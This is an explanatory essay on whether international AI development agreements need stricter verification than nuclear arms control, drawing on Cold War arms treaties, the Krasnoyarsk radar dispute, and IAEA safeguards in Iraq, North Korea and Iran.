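# Should AI Agreements Be Verified to a Higher Standard than Nuclear Arms Control?

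## What does it mean to hold an agreement to a verification standard?

Verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. In nuclear arms control, Washington and Moscow declared to each other the number, types and locations of their treaty-limited weapons. They then checked these declarations with satellites, on-site inspections and radar that tracked missile tests, as Mauricio Baker describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). The two governments signed treaties even though neither could rule out that the other had hidden some warheads.

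Governments and companies are discussing limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and any such limit raises the old question of how sure each state must be of catching a cheat. Some argue that states must be nearly certain, because a single hidden AI project could decide the contest between great powers, whereas a few hidden warheads could not. Others think AI capability builds up gradually and spreads, so the imperfect verification used in nuclear treaties would be enough for AI too.

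According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), verification is meant to expose violations so that others can act on them, deter states from cheating, and give honest parties a regular way to show their honesty. Deterrence gets harder as the expected gain from cheating grows. A one-in-three risk of exposure may deter a government that expects a modest gain, but it may not deter one that expects to win a long rivalry outright.

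Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, separates monitoring, which gathers information, from verification, in which political leaders judge from that information whether a state is complying. The nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963 show how much such judgments can differ. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). Seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the doubtful sites, where they could also spy. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and no technical expert had derived either. The two sides had other differences as well, and the talks produced no comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

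### The four parts of a standard

A verification standard specifies how large a violation the parties must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon, for an agreement to be acceptable. The closest thing to an official American standard comes from Paul Nitze, who negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. *FMCT Verification* (Ford 2009) quotes him as saying that if the other side broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States could detect this "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Nitze's formula covers the size of the violation, the deadline for detecting it and the response, but not the probability of detection. Much of the later dispute over "effective" verification has been about that probability.

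Choosing what size of violation must be detected means choosing which violations to tolerate. Total certainty is unobtainable, as Krass wrote in the opening pages of a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, so the useful question is how much evasion would matter militarily. A dozen hidden warheads might be trivial in a country with thousands but alarming in one that is supposed to have none. Small breaches can also add up, and Secretary of State James Baker later widened Nitze's formula to include patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate danger.

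A probability of detection means little without a time period. Suppose a monitoring system has a 50 percent chance each month of detecting a hidden project. The chance that it has detected the project is 50 percent after one month, about 88 percent after three and about 98 percent after six. The system is excellent against a project that needs a year to do any harm, but it has only an even chance of catching one that needs a month. These figures also assume that each month's chance of detection is independent of the others. A very good hiding place would undermine that assumption, because whatever defeated the monitors one month would probably defeat them the next.

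Incomplete coverage is a further complication. Harack and colleagues imagine a foolproof system installed on 80 percent of a state's computing hardware and ask how much the other side should worry about the remaining 20 percent. They give no general answer. The level of concern depends on what a cheat could do with that 20 percent, which is again a question of size.

Ifft considers the fourth part, the response to violations, probably the weakest part of verification regimes and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran, where the difficulty lay in dealing effectively with violations. Early detection is of little use to a state that can only protest, and less necessary for one that can quickly restart its own suspended programme. The four parts therefore trade off against each other, and "a higher standard than nuclear arms control" could mean detecting smaller violations, detecting violations more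 reliably or sooner, or responding to them more forcefully. An agreement might need to be stricter in only one of these respects.

### An agreement to declare large training runs

An AI model is a program that developers create by processing vast amounts of data on specialised chips. This process is called a training run, and using the finished model to do work, such as writing software or analysing intelligence, is called inference. Both use compute, the processing power that states and companies measure in operations or chips. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Because compute needs physical machinery, many proposals rely on a compute threshold, an agreed amount above which a state must declare a training run or may not conduct it at all.

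Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, gives an example of the first type that makes a good reference case. In it, the United States and China agree to carry out training runs above a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers only if they declare the runs in advance and allow monitoring. National law requires laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat receives narrowly specified reports of chip use, compares them with chip inventories and other evidence, and asks for controlled access to a site if it finds a discrepancy. The two countries agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences.

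This deal is meant to give each side warning of the other's AI development. Either side may train as large a model as it likes, provided the other knows. A state cheats by running a covert project, meaning AI development that it hides from the other party, and gains the advantage of surprise.

An AI agreement has to address all four parts of a standard. The parties must decide how large an undeclared training run the system has to detect, how to add up a run that a cheat has split among several sites, and how probable detection must be. On timing, Wasil and colleagues want detection before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Daley argues that a regime that finds the run only after the model exists and has been copied provides "information, not a warning". For the response, Daley suggests graduated steps such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access.

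The training-compute threshold is a proxy for the capabilities the parties fear. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from a run below the threshold, and operators can give a model new abilities without retraining it by spending more compute on inference. A state could therefore comply with the threshold and still surprise its rival. Daley accepts this but defends training compute as a near-term target, because a very large run is a visible industrial operation that needs chips, power and coordination.

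### Why the question is live in 2026

No state has yet accepted a verified limit on AI development, but the demand for one, once marginal, now also comes from within the leading companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The statement, quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately.

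Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments that takes the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei still opposes a pause. The proposals are domestic, which limits their use for verification between states. An evaluator inside an American company may reassure the American government, but the Chinese government learns nothing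 unless an agreement provides for sharing the findings, and it has little reason to believe them unless it can check the evaluator's work.

Diplomacy between the United States and China is at an earlier stage. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, and classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has urged Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

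Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation, but could after about five years of serious effort, perhaps fewer. China would also have to accept the terms, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

### Two arguments about the standard

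The case for a stricter standard than the nuclear one is a chain:

1. Nuclear arms control could overlook small violations because each side had a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and a few hidden warheads did not endanger it.
2. One hidden training run could produce a model far ahead of anything the rival has, all the more so if the model then speeds up work on its successors.
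3. The cheat could turn that model into a decisive advantage: a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, who can no longer catch up or retaliate.
4. It could do this before the same capability reached others and wiped out the lead.
5. Neither the training nor the use of the model would reliably give the project away in time.
6. A single missed violation could therefore be irreversible, so detection must be nearly certain and must come early.

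People in power already voice the central premise, though they seldom connect it to verification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China were to pull ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters," as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the milder claim that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, but an altered balance is much less than a decisive advantage. Bessent was explaining why the United States cannot pause, which shows how easily the same premise can be used to argue against any agreement.

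Those who would accept nuclear-style tolerances reason differently:

1. Nuclear agreements proved worth having although nobody could verify them perfectly.
2. National power from AI accumulates out of many things, including chips for inference, energy, industry and armed forces that know how to use the technology, so one extra training run adds an increment, much as extra warheads do.
3. Rivals catch up, by their own work or by copying, while the cheat is still learning to exploit its lead.
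4. A project big enough to matter needs so many chips and people, and so much power, that it will probably leave traces, and using the model will leave more.
5. The injured state would therefore have time to respond, and a missed violation would cost it something it could recover.
6. The tolerances of nuclear arms control would suffice, and insisting on near-certainty could sink an agreement worth having.

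Bauschard (2026), in the personal newsletter *The Race to What?*, challenges the second premise by asking how a small lead in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, logistics and alliances still matter. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, also sees AI as a general-purpose capability that rests on an industrial base, but concludes that the counting and capping of arms control is the wrong tool for it altogether. Mauricio Baker comes closer to the full argument. He argues that enough preparation would reduce the difficulties of verifying AI treaties to levels that nuclear arms control has managed.

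Both camps can accept that the standard should rise with the harm a missed violation would do. Suppose a state tolerates a one-in-five chance of missing some violation. For another violation that is just as likely but a hundred times as harmful, it would have to cut that chance to one in five hundred to keep the expected loss the same. Past treaties roughly fit this rule. Harack and colleagues note that states refused for decades to conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations unlikely to threaten them seriously. Fears for the biotechnology industry's trade secrets also stood in the way of inspections, so the rule doesn't fully explain the missing protocol.

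The disagreement is therefore about facts: how far ahead one run could put a state, how long the lead would last, and how much of the project others could detect. The answers also affect whether there would be an agreement to verify. Daley's agreement presupposes that neither party expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead did give a state a durable and decisive advantage, the leading state would have little reason to join, because warning its rival would only reduce the advantage it hoped to gain. Stricter verification might then reassure the state that was behind, but it would give the leader no new reason to sign.

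## Why could nuclear arms control tolerate small undetected violations?

The claim that a few hidden warheads could not endanger a second strike goes back to a handful of American strategists who asked, around 1960, what a nuclear force must be able to do to deter an attack.

### Counting the weapons that survive

Many writers of the time thought even a small nuclear force would deter an attack. One journalist claimed that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that the ten bombers would almost certainly never take off. Even if the Air Force spread them over ten bases and gave them extraordinarily strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack. To deter an attack, a force has to survive it, receive the order to retaliate,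 reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there and destroy its targets. The relative sizes of two arsenals are a poor guide to whether either could do all this.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, first published in 1959, observed that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of survival. He defined the balance between two nuclear powers as stable when neither side can, by attacking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. Each side has reason to want its rival's retaliatory force to be safe too, because a government that fears losing its weapons is tempted to use them early. Schelling and Morton Halperin built their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) around this common interest. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, quotes their view that the "most mischievous" feature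 of strategic weapons was the advantage they might give to whoever started a war. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which dates from 1960, argued that each arms control measure had to be judged by its effect on stability, which was unlikely to depend on whether the measure meant more weapons or fewer.

In his 1959 essay, Schelling also calculates how many missiles a cheater would have to hide. Suppose that a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter one, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of its missiles. If both sides have 200 missiles, an attacker who fires all 200 can expect to leave 100, so a few hidden missiles would be enough to bring the expected number of survivors below 100. With 400 on each side, the attacker needs more than 800 and would have to hide over 400. With 800 on each side, it needs more than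 2,400 and would have to hide over 1,600. Large arsenals therefore made small-scale cheating pointless, but deep cuts could make it worthwhile again.

Schelling called this a greatly simplified view. It assumes that each missile destroys at most one target and that the attacker cannot check the results of one salvo before firing the next. Both superpowers later built missiles with several warheads. An attacker with 800 missiles carrying three warheads each would have had 2,400 shots without hiding anything.

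Extra warheads do not help an attacker destroy submarines it cannot find. Suppose states A and B each deploy 1,550 warheads, the limit in the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. B keeps 400 of its warheads on ten submarines that A cannot locate. (The submarine figures here and below are illustrative.) If A secretly deploys another 150 warheads, it can hit more targets on land, but B can still retaliate with at least 400.

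Now suppose the treaty also bans new methods of tracking submarines, which no real treaty did, and A secretly develops one that finds nine of B's ten submarines. If A attacks, B can count on only 40 warheads surviving. This one violation has removed nine-tenths of B's assured retaliation without adding anything to A's arsenal.

Strategists disagreed about whether a force as small as 40 would still deter. The historian Francis Gavin (2026) recounts in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that some believed a few survivable weapons were plenty. Wohlstetter was less sure, and thought that modest civil defence might limit the damage from ten bombs to what an attacker could bear. But B would have lost far more to the tracking method than to the 150 warheads. Whether nuclear arms control could tolerate a violation depended on what the violation could do to the other side's ability to retaliate,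 and the number of extra warheads was a poor guide to that.

### The record of the superpower treaties

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first agreements in 1972. An interim agreement capped offensive missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty capped defences against them. Each party checked compliance with its own satellites and other intelligence. The Soviet Union had refused inspections for fear of spying, according to Mauricio Baker, so the United States accepted gaps partly because it could not get anything better. American analysts still thought cheating could do harm. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, a study the US government has since declassified, says that parties can do without verification if they trust each other, or if violations would be either obvious or unimportant. Perry did not think that either condition held for the SALT agreements.

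From 1987 the two sides also let inspectors in. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 and New START of 2010 cut long-range forces. Inspectors counted and measured what they found at declared sites, under annual quotas of 10 to 28 visits. Under the first two treaties, teams of 30 monitors also lived next to missile assembly plants and checked any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. New START's negotiators dropped this arrangement, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

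Even these systems left a lot unchecked. Inspectors visited only declared sites, so the parties relied on satellites and spies to find hidden missiles. New START limited deployed warheads but not stored ones, so either party could legally own far more than 150 extra warheads as long as it did not mount them on missiles.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification provisions. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START I and its inspections had ended. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because a larger arsenal would cost too much to maintain. The treaty is weak evidence that arms control could tolerate undetected violations, since its limit applied for a single day. Baker quotes the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who dismissed the treaty as "domestic political theater".

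Across the three treaties with inspections, Baker found one allegation of a secret and serious violation. The United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The accusation came about five years after development had begun, but Russia had not finished testing the missile, and American intelligence may have been unable to tell any earlier that it broke the treaty. Five years after the first accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of these missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. The United States nevertheless withdrew, so a violation far too small to threaten its ability to retaliate was still politically serious enough to end the treaty.

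A record with so few violations is hard to interpret. As far as anyone knows, neither side ever tried to build a strategic force far above the limits, so nobody knows how well the monitoring would have detected one. The record also leaves out any violation that was perfectly hidden. Inspections may have deterred both governments, or both may have seen little to gain from cheating. The latter possibility matters for AI, where the temptation to cheat may be much greater. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which watches for states building a first bomb, has faced more determined cheats and has a more mixed record.

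Russia suspended its participation in New START during its invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals, so people who ask whether AI needs a higher standard than nuclear arms control are comparing it with past practice.

### Missile defence and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The superpowers were much stricter about missile defence than about numbers of warheads. A missile defence threatens retaliation by stopping warheads that survived a first strike. If few survived, even a defence that could do little against a full attack might stop most of them. Suppose A has 100 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping one warhead. Against B's 400 submarine warheads, they would stop about 50. If A first destroyed nine of B's ten submarines, it could fire two or three interceptors at each of the remaining 40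 warheads, and fewer than ten would get through.

The ABM Treaty kept missile defences very small. It limited each side to two sites with 200 interceptors in total, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site with 100, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002). The Federation of American Scientists wrote in March 1984 that, with 5,000 warheads on submarines that were very hard to attack, perhaps only a missile defence could shake American confidence in deterrence.

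The treaty also forbade either side to "provide a base" for a defence of its whole territory. Interceptors need large radars to direct them, and such radars take years to build. A state that already had the radars could have added interceptors comparatively quickly. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, where they could warn of an attack but were badly placed to manage a defence of the interior.

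In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was close to important Soviet missile bases and almost 3,000 miles from the country's northeastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviet government maintained that it was for tracking objects in space. American analysts feared it would be the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defence, directing interceptors towards incoming warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that they concluded construction had begun several years before the satellite found it, and expected the radar to start operating in 1987.

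The dispute lasted almost seven years. In July 1988 Soviet officials offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). Construction stopped that October. The United States refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was dismantled, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to dismantle it without conditions. A month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar was an open violation (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Evidence that dismantling had begun came only in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*).

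Americans disagreed about how much the radar mattered. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report of the time, quoted an unnamed expert who called its discovery the beginning of the end of the treaty's constraints on the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists thought the Soviet violations then alleged had little strategic importance, and pointed out that a single large, vulnerable radar was not a new defence system. Both views are defensible. One radar could not have stopped an American retaliation, but it could have shortened the time the Soviet Union needed to build a defence that might.

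Krasnoyarsk was a qualified success for verification. The satellites missed several years of construction but detected the radar about four years before it was due to operate. The United States had time for a slow diplomatic response because the unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no military advantage. The delay would have been far more dangerous if the violation had taken effect within months.

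Negotiators treated missile defence more strictly by banning an early, slow and highly visible step towards the capability they feared, so that they would not need to detect the capability itself. Developing a secret method of tracking submarines might involve no such step. Verification of the ABM Treaty was no more intrusive than verification of the cap on offensive missiles. Both relied on satellites, and the inspections that began in 1987 were for offensive missiles.

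### Was retaliation ever that secure?

The argument so far assumes that each side's retaliatory force was safe. Wohlstetter did not believe this in 1958 and called the balance precarious. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a February 1959 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited him in arguing that deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal".

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press raised a modern version of this doubt in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces to prevent or weaken retaliation. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have made hardened silos less safe and that better sensors have made mobile missiles and submarines easier to find. Even before these advances, the US Navy followed Soviet missile submarines during much of the Cold War, so Soviet leaders could not always be as sure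 of their submarines as B is in the example.

Small violations may have been more dangerous than they seemed. In Schelling's calculations, which gave each side 800 missiles, a cheating side had to hide over 1,600 more missiles if each shot had a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. It had to hide only about 375 at 80 percent, and none at 90 percent. Extra warheads are harmless only while the other side's force has a wide margin of safety, and a government can misjudge that margin.

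American policy also fits poorly with the idea that retaliation was unstoppable. Gavin points out that the United States pursued both stability and nuclear coercion, which often conflicted. It had promised to defend allies in Europe against larger conventional forces, and a threat to use nuclear weapons on their behalf was hard to believe if carrying it out meant national suicide. Jervis quotes the strategist Colin Gray as arguing that the United States could not accept a degree of stability that ruled out using strategic nuclear weapons first. People who reasoned this way wanted Soviet forces to be vulnerable.

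Gavin also asks why the superpowers needed treaties to limit their weapons if secure retaliation came so easily that extra weapons made no difference. Part of the answer is that Schelling and Halperin gave arms control purposes besides preventing war. The Stimson Center summarises these as reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition and limiting the violence of any war that did occur. Arms control can still provide such benefits when there is a little cheating, since 150 hidden warheads would not cancel the savings on thousands that neither side built.

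Defenders of the theory can also reply that an attacker needs almost complete success. Suppose that A has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of B's ten submarines, and that the outcomes are independent. A's chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent, so there is a 40 percent chance that at least one survives with its 40 warheads. Few leaders would start a war on those odds. The outcomes would not be independent if A had broken a code that all ten boats use, because it might then find every one. But A could hardly test this method against the whole fleet without warning B, so its leaders would have to risk their country's survival on an untested system.

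Leaders also seem to have been more cautious than the calculations required. The United States had far more strategic nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, yet Jervis describes both sides as afraid the confrontation could escalate to nuclear war. He quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who attributed President Kennedy's urgency near the end of the crisis to fear of human error. That fear did not depend on a precise estimate of how many Soviet weapons would survive an American attack.

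Finally, a threatened state can adapt. The Soviet navy began keeping many of its missile submarines in defended waters close to home, where American submarines had more trouble following them. But adapting takes time, and a state won't try until it knows or suspects that its forces are vulnerable.

These replies make a deliberate first strike look unlikely through most of the Cold War, but some secret gains could still have been dangerous. Advances in missile accuracy and submarine tracking could have done the most to undermine retaliation, and the treaties limited neither, apart from some restrictions on missile testing. Schelling thought the United States had to look for ways to detect submarines, if only to learn how to protect its own, while hoping that none existed. Each side dealt with the danger through its own research and countermeasures, so the superpowers never had to agree on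 how reliably they should detect a secret breakthrough. A hidden AI project might produce such a breakthrough, perhaps even a better way to find submarines, and the tolerances in the warhead treaties offer little guidance for that case.

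## Is stopping a first bomb a closer comparison than limiting large arsenals?

The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the weapons of two states that already had thousands. Most nuclear inspections instead serve nonproliferation, which means keeping more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Small violations matter more here, because a state with its first bomb can make threats that it could not make before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, wrote in a booklet from the early 1980s that the political repercussions might be considerable if a state without nuclear weapons could not account for one bomb's worth of material. In a nuclear-armed state, the booklet said, the same amount "would hardly have any political or military meaning".

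Anyone who expects a hidden training run to be decisive can argue that it is more like a country's first bomb than its thousandth, because the cheat would gain a kind of power that its rival lacks. On this view, the agreement should be as strict as the ones that prevent first bombs. Even for nuclear weapons, this argument somewhat overstates the effect of a single undetected violation. The IAEA booklet also stresses that a stock of bomb material is far from a working device, and that a few warheads are far from an arsenal.

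*Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA works inside a state to check that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, while arms control verification works between states, as it did under the superpower treaties. Panda and McKeon complain that AI thinkers often seem to "flow freely between both". A writer in Lawfare, for example, recommends President Reagan's "trust but verify" approach to the Soviet Union, then offers the IAEA as a model for checking compliance. Both could inform an AI agreement. But they differ in whom they bind, who inspects and what happens to a violator, and a standard taken from one may not work without the arrangements that supported it.

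### A bomb's worth of material, detected in time

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The checks, known as safeguards, focus on uranium and plutonium because producing them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb.

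The IAEA's formal objective is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA judges what is timely from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives these values:

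| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a nuclear explosion, and enrichment raises its share of the uranium. The conversion times are cautious because they are calculated as if the state already had every facility it needs and had built and tested the rest of the bomb.

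In the early 1980s the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion within about the conversion time, with a probability of 90 to 95 percent and a false alarm rate below 5 percent. It had put numbers on the size of the violation, the deadline and the probability of detection, while Nitze's formula for the superpower treaties left out the probability. But the IAEA could not specify the response, because it can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council but has no power to stop one itself.

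These numbers are stricter than anything in the superpower treaties, but the IAEA could not always meet them. The 90 to 95 percent figure applied to its accounting of material at declared sites. The IAEA could not calculate an overall probability of detection that included cameras and seals, and it had no figure for secret sites. In 1981 it carried out only about 54 percent of the routine inspection effort it had agreed with states.

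Large plants were a particular problem because inspectors could measure the material in them only to within about 1 percent. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, conventional accounting could not reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a large plant that extracts it from used fuel. The US Department of Energy had also disclosed that 4 kg of plutonium, half the official significant quantity, was enough for a weapon.

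The IAEA also knew that a state might take a little material from each of many plants. It considered this unlikely, because so many people would have to take part, and thought a system able to rule it out would be politically unacceptable. Negotiators of an AI agreement face the same choice over training runs that a violator splits among several sites. Even when a single bomb mattered, governments settled for a standard that they could afford and that inspected states would accept.

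### Iraq before 1991

Safeguards failed most seriously in Iraq, which had joined the NPT. The IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared reactors and other installations at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. According to an IAEA article, the four declared installations took up barely more than a quarter of the site. Iraq used other buildings there to develop ways of enriching uranium, and nobody detected the weapons programme for a decade.

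Davis and Kay, who had both served as inspectors, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq's programme cost perhaps $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991 and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Its main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter ones land in a different place from the heavier ones. The United States had used this method in the Manhattan Project, but most experts had since dismissed it as a route to the bomb. The equipment was not subject to export controls. Iraq ordered the large iron magnet cores from Europe as rough castings, which would not arouse suspicion, and finished them at home.

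At full capacity, a factory at Tarmiya could have produced 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Davis and Kay thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from enough material for its first bomb. They were less sure that the factory would have worked as designed. Only eight of its 70 planned separators were running when the 1991 Gulf War began, and it had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent, far below weapons grade.

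The IAEA had no right to search a country for undeclared plants, and had reassured readers in its booklet that national intelligence services would probably notice any significant one. In Iraq, those services did not recognise what Tarmiya was. During the war, analysts thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American aircraft diverted from another mission hit the main building, and the site's importance became clear only when hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment. A defector's testimony then helped inspectors work out its purpose. Before the war, the IAEA could have requested a special inspection of a suspicious site, but it had never done so anywhere, and no state had given it grounds for one in Iraq.

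Iraq shows the danger of watching only the expected route to a weapon. While the IAEA counted material in declared buildings, Iraq was committing the violation in other buildings, with a method that specialists had dismissed. An AI agreement that monitored only the largest known data centers, or only the usual way of training a model, could fail in the same way.

### What changed after Iraq

In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), the head of the IAEA's Iraq office, blamed the whole international community's assumption that states would keep their promises and that inspectors therefore needed only to check declarations. After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time. They took swipe samples, in which tiny particles of uranium can reveal what a state has done in a building, and received intelligence from other governments. By early 1994, the inspectors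 had removed or destroyed the programme's weapon-usable material and specialised equipment.

Few states would agree to such inspections voluntarily. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the UN's inspectorate for Iraq, says the inspectors' powers there were unlikely to serve as a model because they had followed from a war. The Additional Protocol of 1997, which states may add to their safeguards agreements, was a more general reform. States that adopt it must declare more and give inspectors wider access. If the IAEA then finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use.

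Baker found no known major failure of the safeguards system where the Additional Protocol was in force. The older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although in every known case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it had produced a weapon. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a war exposed the Iraqi programme and discovery did not stop North Korea from building a weapon.

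Inspectors also judged Iraq correctly, but more reliable verification does not help if a government has decided not to believe the results. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. American-led forces invaded that month, and their own searches later found nothing to contradict the IAEA.

### North Korea and the missing response

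In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples at North Korean nuclear sites and found that the government was hiding information about past plutonium production. They asked to see two buildings at Yongbyon suspected of storing nuclear waste. When North Korea refused, the IAEA threatened to press for a special inspection with Security Council backing, as Time's *Bomb Brigades* reported.

North Korea never allowed that inspection. It froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States, but the agreement collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The inspectors had raised the alarm about 14 years before the test. That warning would have met any plausible detection deadline, so a stricter deadline would have made no difference. The other states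 had no response that they were willing to carry out and that North Korea feared enough to stop.

### Iran and breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tied detection to response more closely. A breakout is a rapid move from compliance to a prohibited capability before others can respond. Negotiators measured Iran's breakout time by how long it would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, though building a usable weapon would take longer.

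American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. The deal lengthened the breakout time by restricting what Iran could openly do. Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. Inspectors also monitored its uranium mines and centrifuge production, which made a secret enrichment plant harder to supply. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the parties had up to 24 days to resolve the dispute. That process is tolerable when a breakout takes a year, but it would be useless if a breakout took two weeks.

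An agreement can therefore make detection timely either by having inspectors look more often or by keeping each state further from the forbidden capability. An AI agreement could keep states further away by limiting the chips or data centers each may have, if the states accepted those limits.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the deal's limits. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, after applying it for five years, according to Hiroshima for Peace. By 2024 American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in one or two weeks. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

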